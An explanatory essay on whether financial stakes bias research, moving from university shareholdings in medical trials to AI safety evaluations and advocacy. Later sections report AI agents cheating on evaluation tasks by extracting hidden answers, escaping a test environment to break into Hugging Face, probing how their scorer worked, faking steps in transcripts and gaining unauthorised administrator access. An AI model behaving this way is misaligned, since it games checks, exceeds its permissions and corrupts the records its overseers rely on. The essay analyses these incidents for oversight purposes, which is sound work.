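In the US Government Accountability Office's later *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 121 institutions reported the average percentage stake they held in their start-ups.

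| Average stake in start-ups | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 9.9% |
| 1% to 5% | 43.0% |
| 5.1% to 10% | 32.2% |
| 10.1% to 20% | 9.1% |
| Over 20% | 5.8% |

So 85% of them held 10% or less on average. The practice was fairly new when GAO asked. Of the 155 institutions asked a related question, only a quarter had begun to allow shares in start-ups before 1990, and nearly half began during the 1990s.

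British universities have often taken larger stakes in their spinouts, the companies formed to develop their research, than universities in other countries, although those stakes have been falling. Stakes are hard to compare between countries because they shrink whenever a company issues new shares to other investors. A university that starts with 30% of a company owns 15% after the company doubles its number of shares this way.

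### Whether institutions with stakes report more favourable findings

None of these surveys recorded what the institutions' studies found. In July 2024, Haarmann and colleagues searched for research on institutional conflicts of interest at hospitals, medical schools and other institutions that treat patients. They included 48 publications from between 1998 and 2022. Thirty-two were empirical, but few of those went beyond describing cases.

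Of the 48 publications, 45 named bias in the research process as a possible consequence of institutional conflicts. Haarmann and colleagues didn't separate consequences that a publication had demonstrated from those it had only discussed, and they counted commentaries alongside empirical work, so the figure doesn't show how many publications found bias. Half of the 48 mentioned benefits from intellectual property, a category that included shares and options, while 45 mentioned gifts, endowments or grants.

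Haarmann and colleagues describe no results comparing the findings of institutions that held shares with those of institutions that didn't. They recommend that future work systematically analyze research institutions' financial ties and study outcomes. One of the 48 publications in their review may come close to this: *Analysis of institutional conflict of interest and bias in research findings and reporting* (2021), by Varady, Worsham and Jena. The review gives none of its results, and the title doesn't make clear whether the interests were shares or another kind of financial interest.

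The difference matters because other kinds of money are much easier to study. *Characteristics Of Biomedical Industry Payments To Teaching Hospitals* used a federal database to show that 91% of US teaching hospitals received industry payments for purposes other than research in 2018, totalling $832 million and including substantial royalties. A link between such payments and favourable findings wouldn't show what happens when a hospital's wealth depends on a company's share price.

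Haarmann and colleagues' review could also have missed a relevant comparison. They searched two medical databases and Google Scholar, didn't follow up the references in the papers they found, and left out institutions that don't treat patients. They acknowledge that studies of institutional conflicts of interest don't always use that term. For now, the case that university shareholdings bias findings rests on plausible mechanisms and a few well-known scandals.

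### Jesse Gelsinger, Genovo and Seragen

The best-known of these scandals began in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy young man, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers there were testing a gene therapy for a rare inherited liver disease, using a modified virus to carry the gene into patients' cells.

According to Haarmann and colleagues, the university, the inventor James Wilson and the company Biogen each owned part of another company, Genovo. Genovo funded a new institute at the university, and the institute paid for the trial. Wilson was a professor at the university, a consultant to the company and an investigator in the trial. Patients weren't told about these financial interests during the consent process.

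The physician Ross McKinney discussed the case in a published debate, *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug...* (McKinney and Korn, 2005). He thought that, in retrospect, there had been many clues that the virus was causing problems, and that neither the investigator nor the university had pursued them. The lawyer Alan Milstein argued that investments worth millions of dollars had blinded both. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on his claim.

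The case shows that a university, its researcher and a company can all own part of the same venture while the university oversees the trial. It also shows how such interests could endanger patients, if Milstein was right about why nobody pursued the warnings. But it can't show how Wilson or the university would have behaved without the shares. Investigators with no financial interest also miss warning signs, especially when they believe in a treatment.

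The case also cannot separate the effect of the university's stake from that of Wilson's. The university might have been more willing to question him if he had owned no shares, but his own shares and his commitment to his invention would have remained even without the university's stake. The case is also a poor guide to whether shareholding leads to favourable findings, since the complaint concerned safety and disclosure rather than a paper that made the therapy look better than it was.

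Boston University put a great deal of its own money into Seragen, a biotechnology company with close ties to the university's scientists, and became its main owner. A university that accepts shares for a licence risks little cash, but one that has invested heavily has more reason to want good results because it loses money if a drug fails. Boston University lost most of its investment. People usually cite the case as a warning about how to manage an endowment, and it isn't evidence that anyone at the university distorted a trial.

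### Should a university test its own product?

McKinney thought that the Gelsinger lawsuit had created an unofficial rule against universities testing products in which they have commercial rights. He considered a blanket ban unnecessary, arguing that a university in this position is much like a drug company, which also tests its own products under the FDA's supervision.

His main condition was that a review board from outside the university should approve and oversee the trial. This could be a commercial board or another university's. He acknowledged that commercial boards also have a conflict, because they need to please the companies that hire them. He also wanted independent monitoring of the safety data, thorough audits, and a committee to ensure that researchers submit all meaningful results for publication. He thought that anyone making subjective assessments of patients should be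 as free of conflicts as possible.

The last two conditions would do the most to prevent misleadingly favourable findings, because an outside review board doesn't see how surgeons score pain and may not notice if a failed trial is never published.

His opponent was David Korn, the Stanford dean who at the NIH forum had disputed similar worries about individual scientists. This time Korn took the stricter side, defending an Association of American Medical Colleges task force's position that an institution with a financial interest in a product should presume that it will not test the product on people. It could make an exception only in compelling circumstances, for example if it had a unique capability without which the research would be less safe or impossible.

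McKinney and Korn agreed that an absolute ban would be a mistake, but disagreed about whether outsiders can supervise a university well enough. Korn thought effective supervision would be unfeasible because outsiders would have to involve themselves too deeply in the university's research. He also thought the public couldn't see the safeguards working and would suspect they existed to protect the university's money. McKinney replied that sending trials elsewhere would slow development significantly for a small gain in safety, because nobody is as motivated as the inventor to see a new treatment through.

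Much of Korn's argument concerns public trust, so it would hold even if universities' stakes in companies never biased a finding. McKinney's argument depends more on facts that neither of them had. If inventors' own institutions reported larger benefits than other sites for the same treatment, and independent assessors couldn't confirm the difference, McKinney would have to accept that as a drawback of his approach. Korn's approach would also have a drawback if it delayed useful treatments by several years.

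Korn's and McKinney's rules would have treated the MD Anderson trial differently. Korn's would have required the centre to show that no credible alternative existed, which it might have been able to do because its staff had developed the treatment and already tested an earlier version in 26 patients. McKinney's would have allowed the trial if an outside board reviewed it, but the only board the paper mentions is MD Anderson's own.

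Only 28 of the top 100 US research institutions had a policy on institutional conflicts of interest, according to a 2014 survey cited by Haarmann and colleagues. Medical bodies have recommended that institutions set up standing committees to review their holdings, and clearly separate the people who manage investments from those who run research. There is little evidence on how well either measure works.

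### A comparison within one trial

Researchers can use a multicentre trial to measure the influence of a university's stake. Suppose 11 hospitals test an implant against an inactive copy, and the university that owns one of them holds shares in the implant company. All 11 hospitals have the same sponsor and follow the same plan. If that university's hospital reports a larger benefit than the others, neither the quality of the implant nor the source of funding can explain the difference.

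The university's patients might really do better, though, because the surgeon who invented the implant is likely to be good at fitting it. Independent assessors can check this by scoring the same patients from recorded interviews, without knowing which hospital treated them or who received the working implant. The hypothetical figures below show the working implant's benefit over the inactive copy, in points on a ten-point pain scale.

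| Hospital | Benefit scored at the hospital | Benefit scored independently | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University owns shares | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| University owns none (average) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The hospital with the stake reports an extra benefit of 0.5 points (1.2 − 0.7). The independent scores suggest that 0.2 points of this are real (0.7 − 0.5). The remaining 0.3 points come from scoring that is more generous there than elsewhere.

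This only works if the hospitals' own assessors know, or can guess, who received the working implant. Otherwise, a generous assessor will raise both groups' scores equally, and the measured benefit won't change. The best candidates are therefore trials in which the staff can't be blinded, as often happens in surgery, but somebody has kept recordings or scans that others can assess blind.

One trial wouldn't be enough, because the gap varies between hospitals for many reasons. If its standard deviation across hospitals is 0.5 points, researchers would need about 24 trials like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points. Each trial would include one hospital whose university holds a stake and ten whose universities do not.

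Even with 24 trials, the university with the shares will usually be the one where the inventor works, and her colleagues may score generously out of admiration for her. Researchers could reduce this confounding by leaving out assessors who own shares or will receive part of the university's proceeds, and by including universities that licensed an invention for cash instead of shares. Both kinds of university would have an inventor on the staff, but only those with shares would gain from a rise in the share price. Researchers could also ask the assessors whether they knew about the stake, because loyalty to the university's investment can't affect people who don't know about it.

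Comparing hospitals within a trial can't detect a bias that affects all of them equally. If the university persuades the sponsor to choose a weak comparator, or to abandon a trial that is going badly, every hospital follows the same decision. Detecting that influence requires comparing different trials. Changes in American universities' rules might make this possible, since some universities began to accept shares in the 1980s and others a decade or more later. Researchers could check whether a university's studies of its own licensed products became more favourable after the change, compared with studies at universities that hadn't yet made it. They would need records of which products each university had licensed and on what terms.

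## How far the findings apply to AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model is safe to release and what restrictions it needs.

No published study appears to compare the findings of evaluators who own shares in AI companies with those of evaluators who don't, so applying the medical evidence to them is inference. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers AI research on language, also draws on medical research. It cites Ahn and colleagues' study of drug trials as evidence that financial ties are associated with positive findings. Most of the ties in the drug trial study were not shares, so it offers little evidence about the effect of owning them.

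### Industry ties in technology research

The nearest large study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had authors who had recently worked for, taken funding from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a reader could have identified such a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

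These figures don't include shares, and the most common tie was past collaboration, which may involve no money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't record whether the papers' findings favoured the companies. They compared topics instead, and found that industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms work. They acknowledge they can't show that the companies caused this pattern.

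If companies steer researchers towards some questions and away from others, every individual finding could be accurate and the literature as a whole could still make the companies' products look better than they are. Studies like the one of 509 drug trials would not detect this bias, because they code only the answers researchers reached. It matters for AI safety evaluations because the developer often helps decide which questions an outside evaluator may ask.

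According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know that they should declare payments and stock, but they vary in whether they declare past funding, collaboration or special access to data. This is mildly encouraging about the disclosure of shares, but it describes people who publish in journals. AI developers and evaluators usually publish safety evaluations on their own websites, where no editor asks for a declaration.

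### Who holds what

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the employees who write a system card, a developer's safety report on its own model, often own part of the company. Readers know that the developer wrote the card, but they usually can't tell how much stock each tester owns.

Such shares can be hard to sell or give away. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, kept equity from her earlier job at OpenAI. She has written that she would have sold it sooner, but that opportunities to sell came up only intermittently. OpenAI didn't let her donate the equity or give it to another employee, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it.

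A pledge like this reduces her personal gain but doesn't remove it. If her stake were worth $1 million, a 10% rise would bring her $20,000 instead of $100,000. The other $80,000 would go to causes she had chosen, and she would presumably want them to have more money.

METR, a nonprofit, says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a lot of free access to the companies' models. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. It also competes with the developers for staff, as Elizabeth Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. A recruit from a developer may arrive with shares that she can't yet sell, as Barnes once had.

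Apollo Research, another evaluation group, asks developers to pay the market rate for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses investments from organisations it evaluates and pay that depends on the outcome. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. As worded, this rule wouldn't stop someone with shares in one developer from evaluating a rival.

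The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it has no investors who profit from a favourable finding, though its staff could still personally own shares. The institute helps fund METR, whose other supporters are mostly foundations and wealthy individuals.

An evaluator who owns no AI shares can still have a financial interest in them through a foundation that funds its work. Suppose a foundation holds 40% of its endowment in one developer's shares and gives an evaluation group $5 million a year. If the shares lose half their value, the endowment shrinks by a fifth, and a proportional cut would cost the group $1 million a year. A university department that benefits from the university's stake in a spinout is in a similar position. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees wouldn't cover such a foundation, since a donor can own shares in a company without working there.

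Funders have other conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. A grant-maker may think well of an evaluator's work because they are friends, even if neither owns shares.

### Whether the payoff depends on the finding

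An employee of a large AI developer usually has a weaker incentive in any one evaluation than the surgeon had in her implant trial, because the company's value depends on much more than a single test.

Suppose the employee owns $2 million of shares, and a worrying result would delay a release and reduce the company's value by 2%, costing her $40,000. If she could make the delay ten percentage points less likely by softening her report, doing so would be worth $4,000 to her on average. The same influence over the implant trial was worth $35,000 to the surgeon, while a dishonest vote was worth about $190 to the member of the FDA committee.

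The 2% is a guess, and the estimate depends on it. At a young developer with only one model, a delay might reduce the company's value by 20%, and softening the report would then be worth $40,000. An employee who can't sell for another year has less reason to care about a single result, because other news will have moved the price by then. But she will have the same financial interest in every evaluation she works on in the meantime.

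An AI evaluator's financial stake might influence what she expects to find even if she would gain little from it, as the stakes in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment influenced people's predictions.

The medical evidence most relevant to system cards is the comparison within company-funded trials, where many of the shareholders were probably company staff. Separating the influence of shares from that of a job would be much harder at an AI developer where nearly everyone holds equity than in those trials. Comparing the developer's system cards with METR's reports wouldn't separate them either, because METR's staff also have a different employer, different access to the model and different reasons for doing the work.

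### How much discretion evaluators have

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

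METR then had to decide how to count the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows how the success rate changes with the way cheating is counted, alongside METR's real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate on the ten invented tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
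|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leaves it out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours |

In the invented example, the time horizon would be under 20 hours, about 20 hours or over 20 hours. METR's estimates all come from the same model attempting the same tasks, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. METR also published the other figures and said none of them was a robust measurement. Even with the standard method, somebody has to decide what counts as cheating, and METR noted that the result depended heavily on how it detected attempts to cheat. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could be slightly stricter or more lenient in borderline cases, just as the surgeon could when a patient said his back was "maybe a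 bit better".

The set-up of a test can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The games measure ability rather than safety, but safety tests involve similar choices about set-up. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each position and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. An alternative harness uses features designed by the model's developer that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long games.

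In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These two scores come from different reasoning effort settings. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the low setting, compared with 98.6% and 98.0% with the alternative.

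ARC Prize reports both because the standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the alternative tests a model with the memory features its developer built for it. Neither result is wrong, but readers can easily confuse them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the alternative harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. With both models on the standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%.

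METR and ARC Prize published figures that an evaluator with a financial stake could have left out, so neither case is evidence of bias. Both cases show how much a biased evaluator could change a result without inventing data.

OpenAI had argued for different settings two months earlier. Two of its staff reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. They recommended that anyone comparing models use these settings, which OpenAI also uses in its products.

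This is the AI version of the argument that inventors are the best people to test their inventions. OpenAI's staff understood the model well enough to see that the harness was making it lose its plans. An outsider might have concluded that the model was bad at the games, but OpenAI's staff work for a company that benefits from a higher score.

They began looking because low scores puzzled them. A developer that investigates only disappointing results can bias its scores upwards even when every correction is right. Suppose flawed settings make one test understate a model's ability by ten points and another overstate it by ten. The average error is zero, but if the developer fixes only the flaw behind the low score, the average score will be five points too high.

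### Publication, protocols and repetition

A developer decides what goes into its own system card. Outside evaluators have more freedom, but may still need the developer's approval to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review.

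METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had attached a similar note to its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model.

There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to suppress a conclusion, but the arrangement gives a company some of the control that Boots had over Betty Dong's thyroid study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* advises journal reviewers to take particular care when company scientists could have had a "first look" at results, because those scientists might quietly change or abandon a project. If developers did this with safety evaluations, the published evaluations would look too favourable even if no evaluator owned shares.

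Fixing the method in advance would limit an evaluator's freedom to choose a convenient result. METR's rule on cheating and ARC Prize's standard harness both do this to some extent. But models change quickly, so a rule written for one may produce an uninformative result for the next. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and if METR had followed its rule and published only the 11.3-hour estimate, readers would have learned less.

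Independent repetition is the best protection against bias because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. Repeating some AI tests is easier than repeating a drug trial. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and 25 of its games, so anyone who can pay for access to a model can check the effect of the two settings. It keeps the games behind the headline scores partly private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating those exact tests.

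Many safety evaluations are harder to repeat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions and let it read the model's raw reasoning. An outsider would need the same access to check METR's conclusions, and OpenAI would decide whether to grant it.

### Which finding a shareholder would want

A shareholder in a drug company wants a trial to show that the drug works and is safe. Trials usually measure these separately, and both results can be favorable. In AI, a single result can suggest both that a product is valuable and that it is dangerous. A model that can work alone on software for 270 hours would be valuable to customers, but it might also be able to automate the development of more powerful AI.

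Suppose an evaluator owns $500,000 of a developer's shares. In this invented example, a finding that the model is highly capable raises the company's value by 6%, and a finding of serious danger lowers it by 10% by delaying the model's release.

| Finding | Change in company value | Evaluator's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable, no serious danger | +6% | +$30,000 |
| Highly capable and dangerous | −4% | −$20,000 |
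| Less capable than expected | −4% | −$20,000 |

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company gains most if its model appears both powerful and safe. She would therefore have a reason to score it high on a puzzle benchmark and low on a test of whether it can design a weapon. Anyone who only checked whether shareholders reported higher scores than other evaluators might find no difference, because the two biases could cancel out. Researchers would need to code findings about ability, danger and safeguards separately.

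If investors see a dangerous model as a sign that the company is ahead, and nobody delays the release, a finding of danger could raise the share price. An evaluator who owns shares might then exaggerate the danger. The direction of the bias would depend on whether the finding has consequences, such as a delay required by law or by the developer's own policy.

An evaluator who owns shares in one developer might judge a competitor's model more harshly, because delaying the competitor could help the developer she has invested in. But if her finding frightened customers or led to new rules for the whole industry, her shares would fall too. Votes on FDA committees are a reason not to assume that she would be harsher, since members with ties to a competitor supported the sponsor's product at least as often as their colleagues did.

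Evaluators' beliefs could bias them in either direction. Someone who joins a developer because she thinks it is unusually careful may write a favourable system card even if she has sold her shares. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, so a person who takes a job there probably worries about AI more than most people do, and might read an unclear result as a sign of danger. Both are examples of allegiance, which a rule about shares would not prevent.

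### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task in the test, ExploitGym, was to exploit software flaws. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a joint 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

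The two reports let readers compare a company's judgment of its own models with outsiders' judgment of the same event. OpenAI wrote one. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the outsiders' conclusions after six days on OpenAI's premises.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Was the behaviour unusual? | An "outlier scenario" with a rare combination of causes | Outside their remit |
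| What were the agents looking for? | Mainly solutions to their tests | Mainly information about how the automated scorer worked |
| Did they falsify records? | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained faked steps, all small tests |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Little evidence of it | Only rarely |
| Would OpenAI's normal safeguards have caught it? | Yes | Outside their remit |

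Wijk and colleagues disagree most sharply with OpenAI about the records. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because the agents' preparations for faking a step remained visible in the transcripts, and OpenAI may have meant that the official log was intact in that sense. Even so, someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably be more confident in the records than Wijk and colleagues were, since they said they couldn't rule out having missed subtler tampering.

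OpenAI's most reassuring conclusions were about its safeguards and how unusual the incident was. It reported, for example, that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't check these conclusions, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

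OpenAI also published much that reflected badly on it. It reported that its staff had noticed agents using an improvised message board in late May, and that on 27 June its on-call team advised that there was no need to stop an evaluation in which agents were misusing the same system. It also reported that cheating had become more common during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot", as did Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. A company concerned only with its valuation might have said less, but it might also have disclosed these facts for fear that someone else would reveal them later.

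The admission doesn't clearly go against OpenAI's interests either, because saying that its models can break into well-defended systems also implies that they are powerful. OpenAI added that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. This may well be true, but it also presents the danger as a problem for the whole industry.

OpenAI did not pay the outside investigators, but they had other reasons to be lenient. They used about $400,000 of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this worry had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

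The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack they were investigating. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

Outside evaluators can also reach too favourable a conclusion when they have seen only part of the evidence. On 26 June METR wrote that the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch more serious problems, and praised the company's extensive internal monitoring. OpenAI later said that, on the same day, agents in a test had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. METR had cautioned that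 nobody could properly check the monitoring without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

None of this isolates the effect of owning shares. OpenAI would have had legal and reputational reasons to present the attack favourably even if none of its staff owned equity. Its investigators also saw more of the evidence than the outsiders did, so the comparison is weaker than one between FDA committee members who vote on the same data.

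### Rules on evaluators' shares

Wijk and colleagues' visit resembled embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer, but was shorter. Apollo Research's rule would bar an evaluator who owns shares in that developer from evaluating it, but would let her keep shares in its competitors. The AI news publication Transformer has a broader rule in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, which bars staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover and from owning AI-related funds. A similar rule for evaluators would also apply to shares in competitors, but it could exclude former employees who know a developer well and can't yet sell their shares in it.

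A rule against owning shares would be harder to apply to developers' own safety staff, because equity often makes up much of their pay. If a developer withheld that equity without replacing it, safety jobs would pay less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the capability jobs instead. The developer could pay the same amount in cash, but employees' conclusions could still be biased by their reliance on the job, their loyalty to colleagues and any shares they already owned.

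## How far the findings apply to public advocacy on AI safety

Public advocacy is harder to check than an AI safety evaluation, which someone else can, at least in principle, repeat. Advocates use open letters, testimony, essays and interviews to persuade people that a government or company should do something. They choose the topic, the emphasis and when to speak, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what to do.

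Suppose the surgeon speaks in favour of her implant at a public hearing. She describes a patient who walked without pain for the first time in years but doesn't mention two who had infections. Everything she says may be true. Researchers could compare her trial's conclusion with its results, but her testimony has no results to check. They can only record whether she supported the implant and check whether speakers with financial ties support it more often than speakers without them.

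### Public speakers at FDA meetings

The FDA lets members of the public speak before an advisory committee votes. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, the 2026 review that found mixed evidence on members' votes, also found that the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial ties as for those without. If 70% of speakers without ties supported a drug, those odds ratios would mean that 88% to 93% of speakers with ties did.

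A larger, newer study found a weaker link. *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, from Mass General Brigham, describes an analysis by the institution's researchers of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Speakers supported approval in 82% of the testimonies and disclosed a conflict of interest in 43%. Those with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug, which implies support rates of about 87% with a conflict and 78% without, and an odds ratio of 1.8. The review covered studies published up to 2022, so its range doesn't include this result.

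At the other extreme, MDedge's *Speakers at FDA advisory meetings have hidden conflicts* reports that speakers with conflicts at 15 meetings on pain drugs and anaesthetics were "more than eight times as likely" to support approval. This must be an odds ratio, because a ratio of rates would mean that at most one in eight speakers without conflicts supported approval, yet 76 of all 112 speakers did. As an odds ratio, it implies that roughly 90% of speakers with conflicts and 54% of those without supported approval. The figure also counts undisclosed ties that the researchers couldn't date, some of which may have begun after the meeting.

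Speakers' own experience of the drug may explain much of their support. According to Mass General Brigham, 99% of patients and relatives with experience of the drug, often through a clinical trial, wanted the FDA to approve it, so money could hardly have made that group more favourable. A company that pays for patients' travel will also tend to choose people its drug has helped, and they might have said the same if they had paid their own way.

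Pham-Kanter, who studied committee members' votes, made a similar point in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016). She thought that people who spend time and money to speak at a hearing usually feel strongly about getting access to the drug. The article also describes a study of 103 cancer patients who spoke at FDA meetings. Only six were critical, and none of the six reported a tie to the company. But about 30% of all the speakers had ties, so six speakers picked at random would have none roughly 11% of the time.

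### Patient groups that take company money

Companies can also support advocates indirectly, by funding the organisations the advocates belong to. According to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Sprout Pharmaceuticals helped create and fund a campaign called Even the Score while it was seeking approval for Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. When an FDA advisory committee met in June 2015, many of the speakers who supported the drug had received money from Sprout, for example to cover travel, or represented groups in the campaign. The FDA, which had rejected Addyi twice, approved it that year, though nobody has shown that the speakers changed the decision.

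Some people with such ties sit on the committee itself. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined 234 meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties influenced anyone's vote.

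An AI safety campaign, like an AI evaluator, can have an indirect financial tie to AI companies through a donor who owns their shares. The donor's financial interest could conflict with the campaign's aims, whereas Sprout and Even the Score both wanted Sprout's drug approved.

These studies provide little evidence about ownership specifically. The 2026 review lists stock among the ties that speakers most often disclosed, alongside consulting fees and research funding, but its odds ratios cover all financial ties together. When a company invites a patient and pays her to attend, it picks her for what she will say, whereas a shareholder who attends on her own initiative gains only if the company does well.

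### Shares and political views

Better evidence on ownership comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive shares. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the March 2015 election. They assigned 1,036 to receive about $50 or $100 in financial assets and the other 309 to a control group. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian banks, telecoms companies or stock indices, but some people received a voucher to buy into an index.

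Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week, and lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision, so they had a reason to follow the market. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys that didn't mention the investments. When later asked what the study was about, only one participant mentioned the election.

In the control group, 24.8% voted for parties on the left, which in Israel mainly means parties that favour peace negotiations, and 35.8% voted for parties on the right. Among those assigned assets, 30.9% voted for the left and 31.2% for the right. The gain for the left is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011 after adjustment), while the loss for the right is less certain (p = 0.066). The $50 stakes had almost as large an effect as the $100 ones.

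A wish to profit from their votes can't explain why the shareholders shifted to the left, even though moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices. Jha and Shayo tested this explanation by closing a third of the portfolios the weekend before the election. The people who no longer held the assets had shifted about twice as far towards the left as those who still did.

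People who received assets became more likely to think a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but not more likely to think it would help their own finances. They also read more financial news and knew more about the stock market's recent performance. A year later, they were still about five percentage points more likely than the control group to say they would vote for the left.

If owning shares has changed how a surgeon thinks about medical devices, selling the shares the day before she testifies may not reverse that change. That possibility weakens the case for divestment as a remedy.

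In a second experiment, described in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave people in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Political views shifted in a different direction this time, as those who invested in stocks became more right-leaning on questions such as whether success reflects merit or luck. In a 2017 draft, Margalit and Shayo also reported more support for privatising national insurance, and said that 62% of the participants had never invested in shares before.

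Neither change was necessarily a bias. In Israel, the shares made people more supportive of peace negotiations, and someone who favours negotiations could reasonably think the experiment had helped participants notice the costs of conflict. An influence on people's views is harmful only if it makes those views less accurate or leads to worse decisions, and these experiments didn't measure either.

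It is hard to predict from this how owning AI shares affects people's politics. An employee who follows her company's prospects closely might become more worried about an AI disaster, which could destroy the company, or more worried about regulation. Her stake might also be worth thousands of times more than those in the Israeli study. Jha and Shayo warned that larger stakes could give people a direct financial reason to change their political behaviour, which the stakes in their study did not.

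### Equity and silence at OpenAI

Shares can also change what people say without changing what they think. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

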